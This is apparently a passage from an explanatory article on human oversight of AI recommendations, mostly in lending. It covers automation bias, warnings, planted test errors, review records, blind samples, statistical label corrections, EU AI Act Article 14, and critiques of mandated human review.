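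But the specialists in this experiment knew nothing useful that the AI didn't. Suppose that applicants in the "below 50%" group have an average risk of 20%, and an interview reveals something that triples an applicant's odds of default. With exact scores, the officer would put the 5% applicant at 14% and the 45% applicant at 71%, and refuse the second. With the simple signal, she would put both at 43% and lend to both. Hiding the score can cause wrong approvals when the reviewer has information the AI lacks. Her answers may also become less useful for training, because they follow the AI's more closely.

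### Warning people about the AI's errors

Vicente and Matute found in 2023 that people can keep an AI's bias after it stops advising them. Their 2026 paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning prevents this. Participants sorted pictures of fictional tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was always wrong about the ten that had one particular mix of cells. Participants then sorted 25 more without the AI.

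The table gives error rates for the mix that the AI got wrong. Those for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment and group | With the AI | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told that 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told that 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
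| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The second experiment is the best evidence that a warning works, since people who received one made significantly fewer errors overall. The first is less convincing. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising an AI's errors helps more than emphasising its accuracy, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The three groups also did not differ significantly from one another once the AI was off.

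In the third experiment, the warning did little to protect participants from bias while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that it still reduced the bias that remained afterwards, because unwarned participants then made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while warned participants did not. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing warned and unwarned participants directly, and that difference was not significant.

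Warnings meant to reduce automation bias had no visible effect on the use of correct advice in the first experiment, but the task was easy enough that most people didn't need the advice. With harder cases, a warning could make people reject more correct recommendations. People may also follow an AI's errors even when they have an accurate idea of how often it is wrong. In the first experiment, the group told nothing about the AI's accuracy gave the best estimate of its error rate (22%, when the true rate was 17%) but followed its errors most often.

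### Planted errors

Airport security uses a more forceful reminder. Software adds artificial images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners that the images were tests. A lender could similarly mix recommendations it knows to be wrong into a loan officer's work and cancel any that she approves. This would counter automation bias and the overconfidence that comes from not seeing an error for weeks. It would also measure how many errors she catches.

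Research on visual search gives some reason to expect that planted errors would help reviewers. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people miss rare targets mainly because their cut-off for deciding that a target is present shifts, not because they become less able to spot them. Short periods with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep a better cut-off when targets became rare again. None of the studies discussed here tested planted errors as a remedy for people who review AI recommendations.

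A stricter cut-off also makes a reviewer reject more correct advice. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 real recommendations are wrong, a wrong approval loses four times as much as a right one gains, and the reviewer has an ability (d′) of 2. If she uses the best cut-off for the error rate she sees, she approves about 7 of the 10 errors and rejects 5 correct recommendations. If planted errors raise the rate she sees to 5%, she approves only 4 of the real errors but rejects 37 correct recommendations. The lender is then worse off by about the gain from 20 correct approvals. Planting errors is more useful if she was already too lenient or had stopped checking, or if a single missed error would be disastrous.

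The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught most swapped digits but missed most errors that took accounting knowledge to spot. A company that planted only swapped digits would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors. Companies must also remove the planted cases before they train a model on the reviewers' answers.

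### Recording what the reviewer saw, and when

A developer can correct some biases only if the review record contains more than the final answer. A useful record of one loan might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | The officer opens the application |
| 10:31 | She enters her own figure of 150,000 yuan |
| 10:32 | The screen shows the AI's figure of 300,000 yuan, with the model's version number |
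| 10:34 | She files a loan of 250,000 yuan |

The lender can lend 250,000 yuan while the developer trains on 150,000. In the case where the AI was wrong in the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer were 66% accurate in their first answers but only 43% accurate in their final ones. A developer would therefore have gotten more accurate labels by saving the first answers. The time at which the officer entered a figure matters because a figure entered after seeing the AI's would not be an independent judgment.

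If the officer never recorded her own figure, the developer can try to reconstruct it from the weight she gives to advice (w):

own figure = (filed figure − w × AI's figure) / (1 − w).

With a weight of two-thirds, this gives (250,000 − 200,000) / (1/3), or 150,000 yuan. The formula assumes that the developer knows the weight and that it applies to this loan. If her weight was really 0.5, her own figure was 200,000 yuan and the corrected figure is 50,000 too low. A weight of two-thirds also triples any random error in the filed figure. If she always copies the AI (w = 1), her own judgment can't be recovered.

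Recording dates helps with availability bias, because it allows the comparison with colleagues described earlier. Recording probabilities helps with risk aversion. If a reviewer records an 85% chance of repayment but refuses the loan, the developer can keep her estimate and apply the lender's 80% threshold for approval. This works only if she records what she believes, rather than a lower estimate that justifies the refusal.

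### Finding the hidden errors with a blind sample

The officer who reviewed the batch of 100 recommendations approved 84, including 8 incorrect ones, and rejected 16, including 4 correct ones. The developer sees only the approvals and rejections, not which ones were mistakes. To find the mistakes, the developer could ask another officer to judge the same applications without seeing the AI's recommendations or the first officer's answers.

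Suppose first that the colleague is always right. She agrees with the AI on 80 applications, so the officer's approval rate was 4 points too high. That difference understates the problem, because comparing the answers case by case reveals all 12 mistakes. The developer doesn't need to repeat every review. If the colleague judges a random quarter of the cases in each group (21 approvals and 4 rejections), the developer can expect to find two wrong approvals and one wrong rejection.

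Real colleagues make mistakes too. Suppose she is right 90% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the officer's and the AI's. If she judged all 100 cases, the expected results would be:

| | Officer approved | Officer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 84 | 16 |
| Colleague disagrees with the officer | 14.8 (17.6%) | 4.8 (30%) |
| Officer is wrong | 8 (9.5%) | 4 (25%) |

The raw disagreement exaggerates the officer's mistakes because some of the mistakes are the colleague's. For decisions with two possible answers, the developer can correct for this if he knows the colleague's accuracy, s:

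officer's error rate = (disagreement − (1 − s)) / (2s − 1).

For the approved cases, this is (0.176 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 9.5%. The sample must be random within each group and fairly large. With 100 blind judgments of approved cases, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0% to 19%. With 1,000, it would run from about 7% to 13%.

The method fails if the colleague makes the same mistakes as the AI. If the 8 wrong approvals were all for seasonal businesses and she misread those accounts as the AI did, she would disagree with the officer in only 9.0% of approved cases. The formula would then give an error rate of −1.2%. A negative rate is impossible, so the developer would at least notice the problem. But if the colleague shared only some of the AI's mistakes, the result would look plausible and still be too low.

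Hiding the AI's answer also doesn't guarantee an independent judgment, because people who have worked with the AI can keep making its errors. New staff, or staff who work on other products, may be better reviewers for a blind sample.

Adding blind judgments to the training data can also slow the growth of bias. In the earlier model of repeated retraining, officers gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.9, training added 5,000 yuan of distortion in each round, and the error eventually reached 60,000 yuan. If a random fifth of the labels came from officers who had not seen the AI's figure, the average weight would fall to 0.72 and the long-run error to about 28,000 yuan.

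### Correcting for known error rates

A developer can also use error rates to correct the labels of a whole group. Suppose again that 85% of a group of borrowers are creditworthy but officers mislabel a random 10% of the group, so that only 78% have the label "creditworthy". If h is the chance that a creditworthy borrower gets that label and f is the chance that an uncreditworthy one gets it, then

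true share = (labelled share − f) / (h − f).

This gives (0.78 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 85%. A lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment would now correctly accept the group.

Blind samples, planted errors or cases with known answers can supply the two rates, but the rates must apply to the group being corrected. Suppose officers mislabel 20% of these borrowers because their accounts are unusually complicated. Only 71% are then labeled "creditworthy", and a developer who assumes an error rate of 10% will estimate the true share at 76%. The lender will still wrongly refuse the group. The correction becomes unstable when h and f are close, because the labels then contain little information about who is creditworthy. Even when the correction works, it fixes the group's average without showing which individual labels are wrong.

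### Using later outcomes

Outcomes can reveal mistakes that every reviewer shares. For loans, they are available for only two of the four kinds of review:

| | Officer approves the recommendation | Officer rejects the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends granting | Loan made, outcome known | No loan, outcome unknown |
| AI recommends denying | No loan, outcome unknown | Loan made, outcome known |

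A lender that checks only approved recommendations will miss the bottom-right cell, where repayments can show that the officer was right to overrule the AI. A single default doesn't prove a decision was wrong, since a loan with a 90% chance of repayment defaults one time in ten, so the developer should compare repayment rates across many similar loans. Outcomes are less reliable evidence when the decision can change them, as when a doctor's treatment prevents the illness an AI predicted.

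To learn about the unknown cells, the lender can grant a few randomly chosen loans that it would normally refuse. Take the 100 seasonal businesses from earlier. The officer lent to 40, of which 36 repaid, and refused 60, of which 30 would have repaid. Suppose the lender picks 6 of those 60 at random and lends to them too. On average 3 will repay. Each of the 6 had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so each stands for ten businesses, and the estimated repayment rate is

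(36 + 10 × 3) / 100 = 66%,

which is the true rate. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, because each known outcome counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being observed.

Those six extra loans would lose 9 units on average, nearly half of the 20 units that the officer's own loans earned. The estimate would also typically be off by about 12 percentage points. With 100 times as many applications, the typical error would fall to 1.2 points. The lender could lose less by making the test loans smaller, as long as a smaller loan doesn't change the chance of repayment.

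The weights must match the real chances of selection. If an officer picks the six most promising businesses instead of drawing them at random, and five repay, the same calculation gives 86%. The calculation can't be used for a group that had no chance of a loan. Random selection may also be unacceptable, for example where it would mean withholding treatment from patients who need it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

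The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the European Union's AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to keep in mind the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias. The article doesn't mention anchoring, availability or risk aversion.

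The article's duty concerns awareness and doesn't limit wrong approvals. The experiments with warnings suggest that awareness may help but isn't a dependable safeguard. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the law's focus on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can explain the risk to a lender, but the lender decides how many applications each officer must review each day.

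For systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two qualified people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Two checks give less protection than they seem to if both people start from the same suggested match.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July delayed them, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. For systems that are high-risk under product-safety rules, it is 2 August 2028.

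### Whether required oversight works

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that these policies can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, because they accept bad advice and overrule good advice. Second, requiring a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm seem safe and shifts the blame for its mistakes from the officials who bought it to the staff who use it.

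Green illustrates the second flaw with the case of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had chosen to use the system.

Some guidance treats frequent disagreement as a sign of real oversight and warns that a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This can backfire when the system is accurate. If an AI is right in 97 of 100 cases and a reviewer overrules it in 10, at least 7 of those rejections are wrong.

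Green argues that government agencies should have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, and give evidence that any human oversight they propose works. The public would then review this justification, and agencies could not use the algorithm without approval.

Defenders of required oversight can reply that its success depends on how organisations arrange it. In Allegheny County, call workers who could check the original records corrected many of the faulty risk scores. Green acknowledges that result and accepts that asking people for a preliminary decision can help. A regulator could therefore ask for measured results, such as how many realistic planted errors reviewers catch or how often blind judgments contradict their approvals. Article 14 already says people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", which gives regulators a reason to ask for such results.

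This is a good answer to the first flaw Green identifies, and it is close to his own demand for evidence, but it doesn't answer the second. Even perfect reviewers would only make an algorithm more accurate, and Green argues that governments should not adopt some uses at all, such as police facial recognition.
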